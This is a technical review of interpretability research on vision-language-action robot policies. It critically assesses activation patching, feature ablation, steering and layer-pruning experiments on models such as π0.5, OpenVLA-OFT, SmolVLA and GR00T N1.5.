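In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang extend activation patching to whole tasks. They record activations at every time step $t$ of a successful run of task A. They then start task B in its own scene and overwrite the residual stream $H$ at chosen layers $\ell$ with the recording from the same step of A:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

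If B takes longer than A, the injection stops when the recording ends. The study covers more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all simulated. Its five VLAs are π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 (an earlier version of GR00T N1.7) and X-VLA, which has a 24-layer transformer.

To see which task the robot follows, the researchers compare the direction of its actions with the direction of the actions in undisturbed runs of A and B. The override rate is the share of cases in which the robot's actions are closer to those of A, the donor task. The main version of this rate leaves out near-ties.

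| Model | Episodes | Robot completes task B | Override rate without near-ties | Override rate with near-ties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |

For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the last column compares the gripper's velocity instead of the predicted actions, and it covers fewer episodes. Only 5.6% of GR00T N1.5's cases were near-ties, so most of the model's drop from 57.0% to 6.7% must come from using a different measure or fewer episodes. In that model, the injection reliably stopped the robot from completing task B, but there is little evidence that it made the gripper follow task A.

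π0.5's 99.6% looks like strong evidence about the layers the researchers injected, which were 16 and 17 of the action expert, at all 50 action positions. But these are the last two of its 18 layers. Once the experimenter has replaced everything there, only the final output operations remain, and they produce the velocities of the recorded run. In that run, the velocities carried the starting noise $\epsilon_A$ to the finished movement $a_A$, a total change of $a_A - \epsilon_A$. Starting from different noise $\epsilon_B$, the same velocities lead to

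$$a = \epsilon_B + (a_A - \epsilon_A) = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A)$$

Grant, Zhao and Wang confirmed in simulation that injecting activations at the top of the expert, with matching noise, reproduces the recorded movement exactly. Injecting there is therefore close to playing back a recording of the robot's commands. The near-perfect override rate follows from where the patch is applied, so it doesn't show that layers 16 and 17 determine which task the robot performs.

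The results for the other models don't cleanly compare depths either. For OpenVLA-OFT, the overall rate pools injections made at layer 0, 8, 16, 24, the last layer or all layers. SmolVLA's 52.1% averages 78.6% for injections into its action expert and 25.6% for those into its backbone. Expert injections sent the arm to the wrong place, while backbone injections tended to make it stall. Grant, Zhao and Wang infer that the backbone selects the goal and the expert generates the movement. They attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its backbone and expert layers alternate. However, they replaced only the MLP outputs in SmolVLA and left the rest of the residual stream intact, so a weaker intervention could also explain the weaker effect.

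In seven pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks, the researchers replaced the activations in π0.5's last two expert layers with a blend of live activations and activations recorded from a donor, and ran 35 episodes at each blend strength. The robot completed the instructed task in 34 episodes when the blend contained no recording, 19 when it contained 25%, and 3 when it contained 50%. At 50%, its actions resembled the donor's in 34 episodes. At 25%, the live activations still responded to each new image, which probably allowed the robot to correct part of the error.

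### Reaching for where the object used to be

Injecting task A's activations during task B can reproduce task A's movement even if the robot doesn't complete task A. If task A was to pick up a mug on the left and task B's scene has nothing there, the arm reaches left and closes its gripper on nothing. The robot completes neither task, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether it reproduced task A's movement or moved at random.

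The researchers therefore also compared the shapes of the gripper's paths, allowing for differences in speed. In π0.5, the injected path was closer to the donor's in 90.7% of 270 LIBERO-Goal episodes. On the longer LIBERO-10 tasks, it was closer in 45.8% of 24 episodes, and they attribute the lower rate to injected runs ending early. With a random disturbance of the same size, the path was closer to the donor's in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give.

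In one test with π0.5, shuffling the recorded steps lowered the override rate only from 100% to 87%, so their order mattered less than expected from a faithful replay. The rate therefore mostly measures an overall pull in the donor's direction and is weaker evidence that the robot repeats the donor's movements in sequence.

Grant, Zhao and Wang repeated the experiment on a physical UR10e arm, using a version of π0.5 they had trained on seven tabletop tasks. This time they matched the starting noise. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl but the injected activations came from stacking blocks, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials. With the two tasks swapped, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials, and the failures began with a missed grasp. The arm switched tasks in none of the 49 trials without injection and in 1 of 48 with a random disturbance.

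They then moved the donor task's object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. With injected activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and either grasped nothing or picked up another block that was there. Without injection, the policy reached for the object in its new position.

This result shows the difference between a layer where an experimenter can steer a behaviour and a layer the unmodified model relies on to determine it. Overwriting layers 16 and 17 controls where the arm goes because nothing after them can change the movement. But the unmodified policy found the displaced object, so it must have used the image to work out where to reach. The injection bypasses that computation, so it provides little evidence of where in the network the computation happens. To test reliance, an experimenter has to remove or alter what a layer normally contributes while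 the model performs its own task.

Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that π0.5 learns motor programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The injected recordings are tied to fixed positions, but the displaced-object test is evidence that the unmodified policy on the UR10e is not. The claim has better support from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the objects in LIBERO tasks, where π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. This is evidence that LIBERO-trained models depend on familiar positions, but it doesn't show which layers are responsible.

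### Supplying a missing instruction

Injecting activations from a correctly instructed run into a run without an instruction tests whether those activations can restore the goal. On LIBERO-Goal, an empty instruction reduced π0.5's success rate from 90% to 6%, and injecting the backbone activations from an instructed run raised it to 80%. But the injection replaced activations in all 18 backbone layers at once, so the result doesn't show which layers carry the goal.

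In OpenVLA-OFT, a similar injection gave success rates of only 14% to 15%. The paper calls this recovery, but on LIBERO-Object the model had succeeded in 96% of attempts with an empty instruction and no injection. In that suite, the injection probably reduced success more than the missing instruction did.

A smaller edit gives better evidence about depth. The researchers replaced each LIBERO-Goal instruction with the same number of meaningless filler tokens and added one direction to π0.5's activations at those positions. They calculated the direction from the average difference between runs with the true instruction and runs with the filler. With the direction added at backbone layer 2, the robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes. It succeeded in 139 with the true instruction, 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 2 with another task's direction.

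The edit also worked at layer 5, but it had failed at layers 9 and 13 in a pilot. Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that π0.5 reads the instruction early in the backbone. This fits the matched-scene experiments, in which image tokens carried information from the instruction by the intermediate layers. An edit to the instruction's positions at layer 9 may come too late because other tokens already carry the goal. Layers 9 and 13 may therefore still contain goal information, and editing the image tokens there would test whether they do.

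All of these edits supply a goal when no useful instruction is present. Overriding a competing instruction may be harder and may work best at different layers.

### Removing learned features

Sparse autoencoders provide a way to take away part of an activation without erasing the whole layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features:

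$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^\top z + b$$

$W$ holds the features, $b$ is a learned offset, and TopK keeps only the largest values (64 in this study). For a π0.5 expert vector with 1,024 numbers, an eightfold dictionary has 8,192 features. To ablate a feature, the researchers set its value in $z$ to zero and subtract its contribution from the original activation. This preserves the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

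Grant, Zhao and Wang trained more than 520 of these networks on different layers and models, and matched features to concepts such as "open" or "bowl". They then ablated one feature at a time and counted how often the success rate fell by at least 50 percentage points. This happened in at least 40% of tests for most layers of π0.5's action expert and GR00T N1.5's 16-layer action module, but in fewer than 10% for almost every layer of OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA's expert.

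In most layers of π0.5's expert, removing one feature can break a task, so by this measure the expert has no narrow bottleneck. Most layers may each compute something essential, or the experimenter may be removing the same signal at different points, since the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. The activations at expert layers 5 and 11 are similar (CKA of 0.79), which fits the second explanation. Blocking only what each layer adds to the stream would distinguish the two.

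In OpenVLA-OFT, 92% of the ablations had no effect. The researchers attribute results like this to redundancy, where several features carry the same concept. They could also mean the model doesn't use the ablated features. Removing groups of related features would help distinguish these explanations.

The effect of an ablation also depends on its timing. In GR00T N1.5, ablating features only in the early part of an episode reduced success from 100% to 70.3%, almost as much as ablating them throughout. Ablating them only in the middle or late part reduced success to about 86%. π0.5 was most sensitive while the arm was carrying an object. These differences would not show up in a test restricted to the first prediction.

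Zeroing a layer's output gives a cruder comparison. In X-VLA and in GR00T N1.5's action module, this erased the whole residual stream, and success fell to zero whichever layer the researchers chose. In SmolVLA, it removed only one MLP's contribution, and success on LIBERO-Goal averaged 71.0% after zeroing one expert layer, down from 74.8%. Because the interventions differed, these results don't show that SmolVLA depends less on its individual layers.

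Replacing activations with averages shows a sharper difference between layers in π0.5's backbone. The researchers replaced the activations at every token position with the same reconstructed average vector, one layer at a time, and ran LIBERO-Object tasks. Success was zero at layers 0 to 12, 5% at layer 13, and between 60% and 85% at layers 14 to 17. They conclude that late backbone activations depend less on position. Part of the pattern also follows from π0.5's design, because an early replacement corrupts almost everything the expert reads afterwards, while a late one leaves most of the connections intact.

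### Steering at different depths

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered robots through individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. Such a network's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors $w_i$, one per neuron:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

To interpret a neuron, the researchers project its vector onto the model's output vocabulary and find the words it makes most likely. They then choose a group of neurons associated with a word such as "up" and hold their activations $f_i(x)$, which normally depend on the input, at a fixed value throughout the task.

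In OpenVLA, the researchers compared "up" neurons from the first half of the layers, the second half and the whole network on ten LIBERO-10 tasks. The gripper's average displacement along the y-axis was 0.007 for the early neurons, 0.086 for the late ones and 0.098 for the full set. The researchers take this as a sign that explicit concepts of motion are concentrated in the final layers.

The evidence for that is limited. Each half contains 16 layers, so the comparison can't locate a narrow band, and the researchers selected different neurons for each condition. The output vocabulary may also be a poor guide to what early neurons do, in which case the early group would have weak effects because its neurons were badly chosen. The whole-network result adds little independent evidence, since nine of the ten neurons in one such group come from the second half. The tests also only activated neurons,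 and silencing the same ones while the robot lifts an object would show whether the model normally uses them.

Steering neurons associated with "fast" moved OpenVLA's gripper 27.7% farther on average than steering those associated with "slow", but the researchers didn't compare layers for speed. They also steered π0-FAST, a model that generates action tokens, on a physical UR5 arm. Steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, but steering the "high" neurons had little effect. In the speed test, the arm executed the unsteered actions and the researchers only recorded the steered model's predictions, so the test can't show whether slower predictions would make the arm take longer to complete tasks.

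A fixed activation may be too strong at one moment and too weak at another. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) builds on this approach with controllers that adjust the neurons' activations during the task to balance steering against task performance.

Buurmeijer and colleagues compared individual layers in π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and in π0-FAST. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe with weights $W_\ell$ to predict a quantity such as the commanded vertical movement. They then steered one layer at a time by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations, $x_\ell \leftarrow x_\ell + \alpha W_\ell$, and measured the average change in the predicted actions over 50 LIBERO episodes. Larger values of $\alpha$ generally produced larger changes in all six continuous movement commands, and the effect was weaker in later layers.

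This decline may come partly from scale. The researchers note that activations grow with depth, which makes a fixed push relatively smaller. The probe's weights can shrink the push further. If a later layer held the same pattern at ten times the size, a probe would need weights only a tenth as large to make the same prediction, and the push would be a hundredth of its earlier size relative to the activations. Setting each push to the same fraction of the activation's length would make the comparison fairer.

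For whole tasks, Buurmeijer and colleagues used a controller on π0.5 that acts only when the probe's prediction falls outside a chosen range. If the probe predicts a lift of 15 centimetres and the minimum is 20, the controller adds the smallest push that makes the prediction 20. This guarantees the probe's reading but not the robot's movement, so they also measured what the robot did:

| Behaviour | Rollouts per method | Unmodified | Steered |
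|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grasps a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 100 | 28% | 73% |
| Grasps a mug by its handle | 50 | 14% | 74% |
| Chooses a banana instead of a metal fork for a blender | 50 | 52% | 100% |
| Chooses a glass bowl instead of a plastic one for an oven | 50 | 48% | 100% |

These are large changes in completed behaviour, but the whole-task tests don't compare layers, so they can't show which layers the behaviour depends on. In the two object choices, the unmodified policy was also close to evenly split, which probably made steering easier than if the model had already favoured the other object.

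In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann and colleagues (2026) used features learned from π0.5's residual stream to steer which object the robot chose. Grant, Zhao and Wang report that these tests used a physical robot and an empty instruction. The tests therefore show that steering a learned feature can determine the target when the instruction names none, but not that it can override a named target or that the model normally relies on the feature to choose.

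## Removing layers and connections and retraining

An experimenter can also remove part of a network permanently, train what remains and count how many tasks the robot completes. This takes far more compute than patching because every variant needs its own training run, but it shows whether a policy can do without the part. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* used this method to follow up its patching results, in which the connections at layers 23–25 of MolmoBot and layers 14–16 of π0.5 stood out. The researchers built policies whose action experts read only those layers.

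### MolmoBot with three connections or one

In MolmoBot, the researchers deleted every cross-attention block outside the chosen layers. They trained some of the resulting policies from the Molmo2-4B vision-language model, using MolmoBot's usual recipe of 250,000 steps, and adapted others from the released, fully connected policy in 50,000 further steps. Every policy attempted the same 3,000 episodes in simulated houses, 1,000 for each of three tasks.

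| Connections kept | Training | Pick up | Place in target | Place next to object | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 36 | Released policy | 62.0% | 57.4% | 21.2% | 46.9% |
| Layers 23–25 | Reduced from the start | 57.7% | 59.2% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Layer 24 | Reduced from the start | 63.0% | 53.0% | 20.8% | 45.6% |
| Layers 23–25 | Adapted | 56.8% | 55.4% | 23.1% | 45.1% |
| Layer 24 | Adapted | 54.7% | 54.0% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
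| Layer 12 | Adapted | 25.7% | 20.9% | 6.9% | 17.8% |

For the two placing tasks, an episode counts as a success in these figures if the object reaches its goal at any moment, even if the robot then knocks it away. Counting only the final state leads to the same conclusion. The full policy then scores 49.6% and 15.1%, and the policy trained with layers 23–25 scores 50.7% and 18.0%.

The averages have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the full policy and the two policies with reduced connections from the start are statistically indistinguishable. The adapted layer-24 policy is 2.4 points behind the full one, which is close to the limit of what this test can detect. The margin covers only variation between episodes. Training runs of the same design can also differ, but the researchers report only one policy per design.

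### Where the savings come from

Keeping only the cross-attention blocks for layers 23–25 reduces the estimated computation for one action chunk by 33%, from 11.93 to 7.96 trillion operations. The backbone can stop after layer 25 because the outputs of layers 26 to 35 are no longer used, which saves 2.01 trillion operations. Removing the other 33 cross-attention blocks saves the remaining 1.96 trillion. The vision encoder's computation is unchanged.

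The computation saved in the action expert depends partly on how the released code handles context tokens. Each cross-attention block projects the 928 context tokens to the expert's width, and repeats this in all ten flow-matching steps even though the tokens don't change. The researchers say that storing the result would slightly reduce the computation every policy needs. Their figures suggest a larger reduction, because these projections account for most of the 2.13 trillion operations in the 36 blocks. If the code computed them only once, the fully connected policy would need roughly 1 to 1.9 trillion fewer operations, and the saving from keeping only layers 23–25 would shrink from 33% to 22–28%.

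On one H100 GPU, the time to produce a single chunk falls from 311 to 209 milliseconds. With 64 inputs processed together, throughput rises from 21.5 to 30.9 chunks per second. The latency figures must be for a batch size of 1, as in the paper's table, rather than the 64 given in the main text, because a batch of 64 would take about three seconds at 21.5 chunks per second. At a batch size of 1, almost all the time saved comes from the action expert. Storing the projections might therefore give a single robot part of the same speed-up without removing any connections.

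### π0.5 on a real robot

For π0.5, the researchers masked the expert's attention to the backbone in all layers except 14–16. They fine-tuned this restricted policy and a fully connected one from the same base model on the DROID data, then gave each 100 trials across seven tabletop tasks. The restricted policy succeeded in 67 trials and the fully connected one in 64.

With 100 trials per policy, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a loss of ten points. Success rates rose on some tasks and fell on others. The restricted policy put a mug in a bin in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 3 for the full policy, but put a marker in a mug in only 10 of 20, compared with 15.

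Computation falls by only an estimated 5%, from 4.76 to 4.52 trillion operations. π0.5's expert reuses keys and values that the backbone has already computed for itself, so cutting a connection removes very little computation. Most of the reduction comes from stopping the backbone after layer 16, which skips only the last of its 18 layers (numbered from 0).

The restricted policy's successful trials were nevertheless shorter, with a median of 26.5 seconds compared with 34.9, averaged over the tasks. Computation was barely faster, so the robot must have carried out the tasks differently. The researchers suspect that a policy reading only layers 14–16 is less prone to overfitting. But the comparison leaves out failed trials, so the median would also drop if the restricted policy tended to fail in the trials that take longest.

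### Sufficient after training, or used before it?

These policies show that a few connections are enough for a trained policy to complete whole tasks, including the grasping and placing that the patching experiments didn't cover. The original policies may still have relied on other connections, because retraining can move information into the ones that remain.

Suppose an expert has to move the gripper 10 centimetres to reach an object. Layers 20 and 24 both encode this distance, and the expert adds 0.4 times the value from layer 20 to 0.6 times the value from layer 24. If an experimenter cuts the connection to layer 20, the gripper moves only 6 centimetres and misses the object. A little training can raise the weight on layer 24 from 0.6 to 1, so that the gripper reaches the object again. The retrained policy needs only the connection to layer 24, although the original policy got 40% of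 its movement from layer 20.

In MolmoBot's released policy, patching layer 24 alone moved the path just over halfway to the other object, and the remaining connections together still had appreciable effects. After adaptation, a policy that uses only layer 24 keeps about 95% of the full policy's average success. The simplest explanation, and probably the right one, is that the expert learned to get from layer 24 what it had previously also obtained elsewhere.

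Testing the released policy would require keeping its weights fixed. An experimenter could replace the activations passing through the other 33 connections with average activations and run whole tasks without further training. The researchers report only retrained policies. Those trained with few connections from the start provide even less evidence about the released one, since they never had the other connections to rely on. They are evidence that the design doesn't need a connection at every layer for these benchmarks.

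The layer-12 policy is the only control. Its 17.8% result shows that an arbitrary connection can't take over within 50,000 steps, but the comparison changes both the layer the expert reads and the effective depth of the backbone. An expert that reads only layer 12 gets nothing from the layers above it, so it effectively has a 13-layer backbone, compared with 25 layers for an expert that reads layer 24. The policy may fail because 13 layers are too few to locate the object, whatever role layer 24 had in the original.

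A connection above the interface would be a stronger control. Layer 35's output reflects processing by the whole backbone, yet patches near the top of the released policy had almost no effect. If a policy that reads only layer 35 matched one that reads only layer 24, retraining would have made the position of the original interface irrelevant. If it did much worse, the case for choosing layers by patching would be much stronger. Comparing layers 23–25 with three random or evenly spaced connections would also help, as would training a layer-12 policy from the start in case 50,000 steps were too few. For π0.5, the researchers tested no alternative layers, so the real-robot trials can't show that layers 14–16 are better than any other three.

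### Removing whole layers

Cutting a connection leaves the backbone layer in place if later parts of the model still need it. Developers who want smaller models have removed the layers themselves. In an early example, *DeeR-VLA*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained versions of RoboFlamingo, an older robot model, with different numbers of language-model layers. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of chained tasks, the 24-layer version succeeded in 78.9% of tasks and the 6-layer version in 75.7%.

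Yue and colleagues built a model that can stop at several depths. At each exit, it compares the predicted action with the one from the previous exit and stops if the two are close enough. This cut the language model's computation by a factor of 5.2 to 6.5 without reducing performance. So the depth a policy needs can change from one moment to the next. A late layer that most predictions can skip may still matter for a few difficult ones, and an average over whole episodes can easily hide this.

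Three studies from June 2026 permanently remove parts of the model. In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) delete whole layers, so that the residual stream passes the gap unchanged, and then fine-tune the smaller model on the LIBERO robot tasks. The base model has not trained on LIBERO before the deletion, so it first learns those tasks during the "recovery" training, and the deleted layers never had a role in them.

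Sun and colleagues removed layers from an OpenVLA-OFT policy already trained on LIBERO and ran it on LIBERO-Goal without retraining. Success fell from 98% to 78% when they removed 4 of the 32 language-model layers, and to 18% when they removed 8. A model with 16 layers removed before training reached 100%. Each figure comes from only 50 episodes, and they chose which layers to remove by different rules in the two tests, but the gap is too large to be noise.

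*Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) uses CKA, a measure of similarity between activations, to choose which layers to remove. The researchers group neighbouring layers with very similar activations, keep the first of each group and delete the most similar of the rest before fine-tuning. They removed 6 of the 18 layers in both π0's backbone and its action expert, and average success on LIBERO fell from 94.6% to 93.9%. Removing 6 of SmolVLA's 16 layers lowered it from 77.2% to 76.8%. In GR00T N1.5, they removed 7 of the 12 backbone layers, 1 of the 4 layers that process the backbone's output and 8 of the 16 action layers, and success fell from 93.9% to 93.0%.

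The loss was larger than average on long tasks, where π0's success rate fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. On ten tasks with physical robots, the reduced GR00T N1.5 averaged about 75%, compared with 73.5% for the full model. The researchers report no success rates for the reduced models before fine-tuning, but they show that removing the layers greatly narrows the range of the hidden states and that fine-tuning restores most of it. This suggests that the removed layers contributed to the model's computation despite their high similarity scores.

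Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models*, remove smaller units, namely attention heads and the channels of the feed-forward networks. They rank these units by how much their weights changed when the vision-language model became a robot model:

$$\Delta W_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\lVert W^{\text{VLA}} - W^{\text{VLM}}\rVert_2}{\lVert W^{\text{VLM}}\rVert_2}$$

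They then remove either the units that changed most or those that changed least. The table gives OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial after they removed channels from its language model. The intact policy scored 84.7%.

| Channels removed | Share removed | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changed least | 20% | 1.5% | 86.5% |
| Changed least | 80% | 0.0% | 76.4% |
| Changed most | 20% | 76.3% | 85.8% |
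| Changed most | 80% | 0.0% | 80.7% |
| Random | 20% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Random | 80% | 0.0% | 77.6% |

The three ways of removing 20% of the channels differ by up to 75 percentage points before retraining, but by at most one point afterward. The last column alone therefore doesn't show that the intact policy could barely work without some of those channels.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that if a model needs retraining after parts are removed, those parts were probably not redundant. This is mostly right for the intact model, but a collapse in performance can exaggerate how much the model relied on them. As with attention knockout, some of the damage may come from abnormal inputs to the later layers rather than the loss of needed information.

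### Which parts tolerate removal

Sun and colleagues compared the language, vision and action parts by removing either half of the layers or all but the first and last. OpenVLA-OFT has a small action head with few layers to remove, so there they made it narrower instead, from 4,096 units to 2,048 or 256. The figures are average success on LIBERO after training:

| Reduced part | OpenVLA-OFT, half | OpenVLA-OFT, severe | π0.5, half | π0.5, two layers left |
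|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (full model) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Language | 98.3% | 95.1% | 93.3% | 91.0% |
| Vision | 83.9% | 80.2% | 80.8% | 62.4% |
| Action | 94.5% | 89.0% | 93.2% | 26.2% |

The language layers tolerate removal best. Two other models, GigaBrain-0 and Lingbot-VLA, also kept their success rates with half of those layers removed. Reducing the vision encoder clearly lowers success in all four columns. The evidence on the action expert is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The summary calls the action pathway much less tolerant than the language backbone, but π0.5 with half of its action expert's layers does as well as the full model, and it fails only when two of those layers are left.

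Part of OpenVLA-OFT's apparent gain from removing layers, from 95.0% to 98.3%, comes from a weak baseline. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025), which introduced OpenVLA-OFT, reports an average of 97.1% for the full model on the same four suites, higher than the 95.0% in this comparison.

Without retraining, success depends more on which units are pruned than on which part of the model they belong to. When Zhang and colleagues removed an eighth of the attention heads in OpenVLA's language model, success stayed at 84.3% if they removed the heads that had changed most, but fell to zero if they removed those that had changed least. Removing half of the feed-forward channels in π0.5's language model left success at 95.0% or 5.0%, depending on the same choice. So the policy needs some of the language model's heads and channels if it isn't retrained, even though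 most of the language model's layers can be removed if it is.

Removing every attention head from SigLIP, one of OpenVLA's two vision encoders, still left 47.0% success, but removing just the one-eighth of heads that had changed most in the other encoder, DINOv2, left 1.6%. OpenVLA still worked with a fifth of the channels removed from the projector between vision and language, but failed completely with half of them removed, whichever half it was. Zhang and colleagues did not prune π0.5's action expert, so their results don't establish how much of it the intact policy needs.

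They also combined these findings to prune several parts at once without retraining. Pruning π0.5 from 3.6 to 3.0 billion parameters lowered its average success on LIBERO from 96.9% to 93.3%. This is better evidence that parts of the trained policy are dispensable, at least for these tasks, because the remaining parts were not retrained to compensate. With heavier pruning, to 2.5 billion parameters, π0.5 succeeded in 82.1% of attempts. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 52.5% when it lost about a quarter of its parameters.

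### Opposite choices that both recover

If success after retraining revealed which layers a policy depends on, different ways of choosing layers should agree about which ones can go. They don't. Sun and colleagues score each layer by estimating how much the training loss would change without its contribution:

$$I(\ell) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\left\langle \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_\ell},\; h_\ell - h_{\ell-1} \right\rangle\right|\,\right]$$

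Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, so $h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$ is what the layer adds, and the gradient measures how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to that addition. This uses the same linear approximation as attribution patching, but estimates the effect of deleting a contribution instead of swapping it.

To keep nine of π0.5's 18 language-model layers, the gradient score selects layers 0 to 6, 8 and 9, and the reduced model scores 94.0% after training. Selecting by cosine similarity, which removes the layers that change the direction of their input least, keeps layers 0 to 2 and 12 to 17 and gives 90.2%. The full model scores 91.7%. The two selections share only three layers, yet both reduced models score within three percentage points of the full one. In π0, which also has 18 layers, the CKA method removes six layers that the gradient score keeps in π0.5.

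The gradient score also discards layers 14 to 16, whose connections have the most influence in the patching experiments. These results conflict less than they appear to, because patching the connection at layer 14 also replaces earlier layers' contributions, while deleting layer 14 removes only its own.

The deletion is also incomplete in π0.5. The action expert needs keys and values from every backbone layer, so Sun and colleagues keep the parts that compute them, about a quarter of each deleted layer's parameters, and continue to train them. A π0.5 with two language layers left still has 18 connections to its expert, and training can adapt each connection to whatever the residual stream contains after the deletion. By contrast, the policy restricted to layers 14–16 keeps nearly all of the backbone's layers but only three connections.

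The choice of layers matters more when few remain. Keeping only layers 0 and 5, π0.5 reaches 92.2%, but keeping only layers 16 and 17, it reaches 81.9%. Late layers are probably a poor starting point for retraining because they learned to process the output of many earlier layers. That would explain why early layers are more useful to keep, even if the intact policy uses the late ones just as much.

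Removing less from OpenVLA-OFT can do more harm. Deleting half of the language model's layers left 98.3% after training, while deleting only the feed-forward networks from half of the layers left 65.6%, even though the second model kept attention blocks that the first lost. Recovery therefore depends on how well the remaining parts can learn to work together, as well as on what the removed parts computed.

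A smaller network can also learn better from limited data. When trained on a tenth of the LIBERO demonstrations, the full π0 succeeded on 77.7% of trials and the version without six layers succeeded on 84.6%. Removing layers that had no effect would have left success unchanged, so this gain must come from the way the smaller model trains. When success stays the same in other experiments, the removed layers may still have done useful computation, with their loss offset by less overfitting.

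### When a benchmark needs little language

A layer can also seem unnecessary because the test doesn't require what it does. If the mug goes on the left plate in every training and test scene, an experimenter can delete a layer that distinguishes "left" from "right" without lowering the success rate. LIBERO is close to this situation, since π0.5 completed most LIBERO-10 attempts even with an unrelated instruction.

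Sun and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own results, and they repeated the removal on harder tests. LIBERO-Plus alters the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, including the camera position, the lighting, the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. On ordinary LIBERO, π0.5 with 16 of its 18 language-model layers removed had matched the full model. On LIBERO-Plus it did not:

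| LIBERO-Plus suite | Full π0.5 | 9 layers removed | 16 layers removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spatial | 83.0% | 82.4% | 78.8% |
| Object | 88.1% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Goal | 74.8% | 74.4% | 47.2% |
| Long | 76.4% | 66.9% | 64.2% |
| All | 81.4% | 77.6% | 68.8% |

The largest loss is in the Goal suite, where all the tasks share one scene and the robot has to rely on the instruction. With reworded instructions, success fell from 62.9% to 30.7% in Goal but stayed at about 72% in Spatial. One would expect this if the removed layers help the policy understand language and ordinary LIBERO rarely tests that ability.

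Language can't be the whole explanation, because in the Goal suite success also fell from 83.1% to 42.7% when the researchers added noise to the images and left the instruction unchanged. Averaged over the suites, removing nine layers reduced success most when the arm started in a different pose, from 60.3% to 49.7%. The "language" layers also process the image tokens, so a deleted layer may have helped the policy handle unfamiliar views or positions, which ordinary LIBERO also hardly tests.

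The same pattern appears outside LIBERO, though less clearly. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, removing nine layers left success on the easy versions of seven tasks at about 41% but lowered it from 28.0% to 21.4% on the randomised versions. On a physical parcel-sorting arm, π0.5 succeeded in 75.0% of 60 grasps with all its layers, 71.7% without nine and 66.7% without sixteen. Under green light, the full model succeeded in 10 of 20 grasps and the model without sixteen layers in 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

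A stricter test would keep the scene fixed, vary only the instruction, and count an attempt as a success only if the robot does what that instruction asks. Forty of the 100 real-robot trials of the restricted π0.5 come close to this. They were meant to test whether the policy follows language, and each instruction named one of four objects to put in a bin. The policy that reads only layers 14–16 succeeded in 24 of these trials and the full policy in 19. Cutting the other connections did not appear to make the robot worse at following the instruction, but 40 trials are too few to rule out a moderate loss.
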